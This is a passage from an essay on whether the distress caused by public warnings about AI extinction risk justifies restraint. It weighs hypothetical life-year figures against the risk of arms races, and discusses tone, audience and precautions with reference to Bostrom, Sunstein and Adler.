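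Even an effective movement can produce warnings that achieve nothing. After ten prominent scientists have spoken, an eleventh may persuade no more senators and still add to the distress of people who have already heard the message. Whether another warning is justified depends on how much distress it adds and how much further it reduces the risk, not on the good that earlier warnings did.

A warning might also make things worse. A general who hears that superintelligence could overpower humanity may decide that his country needs it before its rivals do. Bostrom describes similar hazards in weapons research, where merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to build one. He adds that drawing attention to a powerful idea can be dangerous even when it is already public. He accepts that thinking about existential risk could do more harm than good, although he would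 like to believe that on balance it helps.

Suppose the warning makes the safety law more likely, as before, but also has a 2% chance of setting off a crash programme in another country that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The law lowers the expected risk by 100 in a million and the crash programme raises it by 200 in a million, so the warning raises it by 100 in a million overall, an expected loss of 32 million life-years. The distress, at 500,000 life-years, is small by comparison. The possibility that warnings will speed up a race is therefore a far stronger argument against them than the distress they cause.

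It is too early to say whether Coxon's posts raised or lowered the risk. Dario Amodei and Bernie Sanders responded with calls to slow or pause development, but Donald Trump's worry about China still weighs against a slowdown.

Break-even analysis can't resolve this kind of doubt because, Sunstein says, it works only when the uncertainty has limits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should go ahead even if they have no idea which figure is right. But if a technology's benefits and harms could each be anything from nothing to an enormous sum, and the harms could even include extinction, regulators can't use the method to decide. Sunstein suggests that AI may raise problems of this kind. Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome doesn't always help either because, he notes, it can mean giving up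 huge benefits or creating new risks that are just as hard to estimate. Someone who fears an arms race and someone who fears unregulated companies could each imagine extinction as the worst outcome of the other's preferred policy.

### Whether distress can outweigh deaths

The calculation treats 500,000 life-years of distress as equal to the deaths of 12,500 people who each had 40 years left. One death therefore counts the same as 400 people each having a year that is a tenth worse. Some people think this kind of addition is wrong in principle, and that minor harms to many people never add up to something as bad as a death. Suppose a rescue team can save a trapped miner only by cutting off the television in ten million homes for an evening. Most people would want the team to do it, and wouldn't change their minds if the number of homes rose to a hundred million.

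If that is right, critics of alarm can't weigh millions of uneasy evenings against lives. Any warning with a realistic chance of preventing deaths would be acceptable, whatever its effect on people's mood. That would make the case for alarm stronger than the break-even calculation does.

But the view is hard to apply to fear of AI. A year of insomnia is much worse than an evening without television, and severe depression can itself lead to death. People also regularly accept a small risk of death for minor pleasures, as a family does when it drives to the beach. A warning that causes distress but lowers the chance of a disaster only very slightly involves a similar trade-off, so it isn't obvious that saving lives should always take priority.

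The objection is more convincing as a complaint that the total hides severe harm. Five million people who each have a slightly worse year lose 500,000 life-years, and so do 500,000 people who each lose an entire year to despair. The second case seems much worse. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off would care less about general unease and more about the minority whom a warning makes ill. They would also give extra weight to the victims of a disaster, who would be worse off than anyone who had worried about it.

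Adler himself has become more doubtful about adding up costs and benefits. Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026) reports that in his new book he questions whether cost-benefit analysis is the best way to judge rules about fatal risks, and argues for a framework that considers how policies change life for people who are worse off. An official who followed this advice could still count fear-days, but would also consider who was having them and how badly off those people already were.

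### What distress should change

People should give distress a lot of weight when deciding how to speak about AI risk. A speaker controls the tone, audience and timing of a warning, and can often reduce the distress without losing any of the benefit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that very frightening messages persuade people better than moderately frightening ones, so the extra fright may add distress without any benefit to offset it. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a particular way of presenting information will stir up harmful states of mind. For example, a vivid account of children dying can have effects that the same prediction in dry prose would not.

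Sunstein, by contrast, thinks that someone who wants people to notice a neglected risk should use vivid images of the worst case. He sees no objection in principle to a government doing so if it answers to voters and the risk is serious. Tannenbaum and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that such images work better than a moderate warning. Sunstein also observes that fear is much easier to create than to reduce. In 2002 he could find no evidence that any strategy reliably calmed people who feared an unlikely danger, and his best suggestion was to change the subject. This is a reason to be careful from the start, since a later correction may not calm people who have been frightened too much.

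The choice of audience can matter more than the tone. If a researcher warns 1,000 officials and engineers about a disaster that could kill a million people, and 5% of them each lose a tenth of a year's wellbeing, the total loss is five life-years. The break-even reduction falls from 1.25 percentage points to about one in eight million, and these listeners can do more about the danger than most of the public. A private warning isn't always enough, because officials may act only when voters push them. The public also has its own claim to be told. But a researcher who can get a faulty test fixed with a phone call doesn't need to warn 100 million people of a catastrophe first.

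Distress is a much weaker reason for or against precautions themselves. Suppose a pause in AI development would delay medical advances and other benefits worth 20 million life-years, another invented figure. If the campaign for the pause also caused 500,000 life-years of distress, the total loss would rise by 2.5%. To make up for this loss, the pause would need to cut the risk of extinction by about 64 in a million, instead of 63. Anyone deciding whether to support the pause should spend nearly all their effort on the size of the danger, the benefits it would delay and whether other countries would pause too.

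Many precautions also don't depend on public alarm. Engineers can cut a test system off from the internet, a company can check who has access to its most capable models, and a regulator can require confidential reports of near misses. Companies can also pause some evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in summer 2026. Sunstein wants specialists with some independence from public opinion to make more of the decisions about risk, mainly so that governments don't overreact to unlikely dangers. These specialists could also require safety tests for a danger that most voters had never heard of.

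But someone has to give the specialists their powers, and companies may resist rules that cost them money. A long pause would probably need broad public support, which campaigners may be unable to win without frightening some people. In such cases the distress is one of the harms of taking the precaution. The precaution can also relieve some of that distress. If a law on independent testing restored the wellbeing of one in five of the 5 million distressed people for a year, the gain would be 100,000 life-years. But Sunstein's example of food labels suggests that the law could instead make some of them more afraid.
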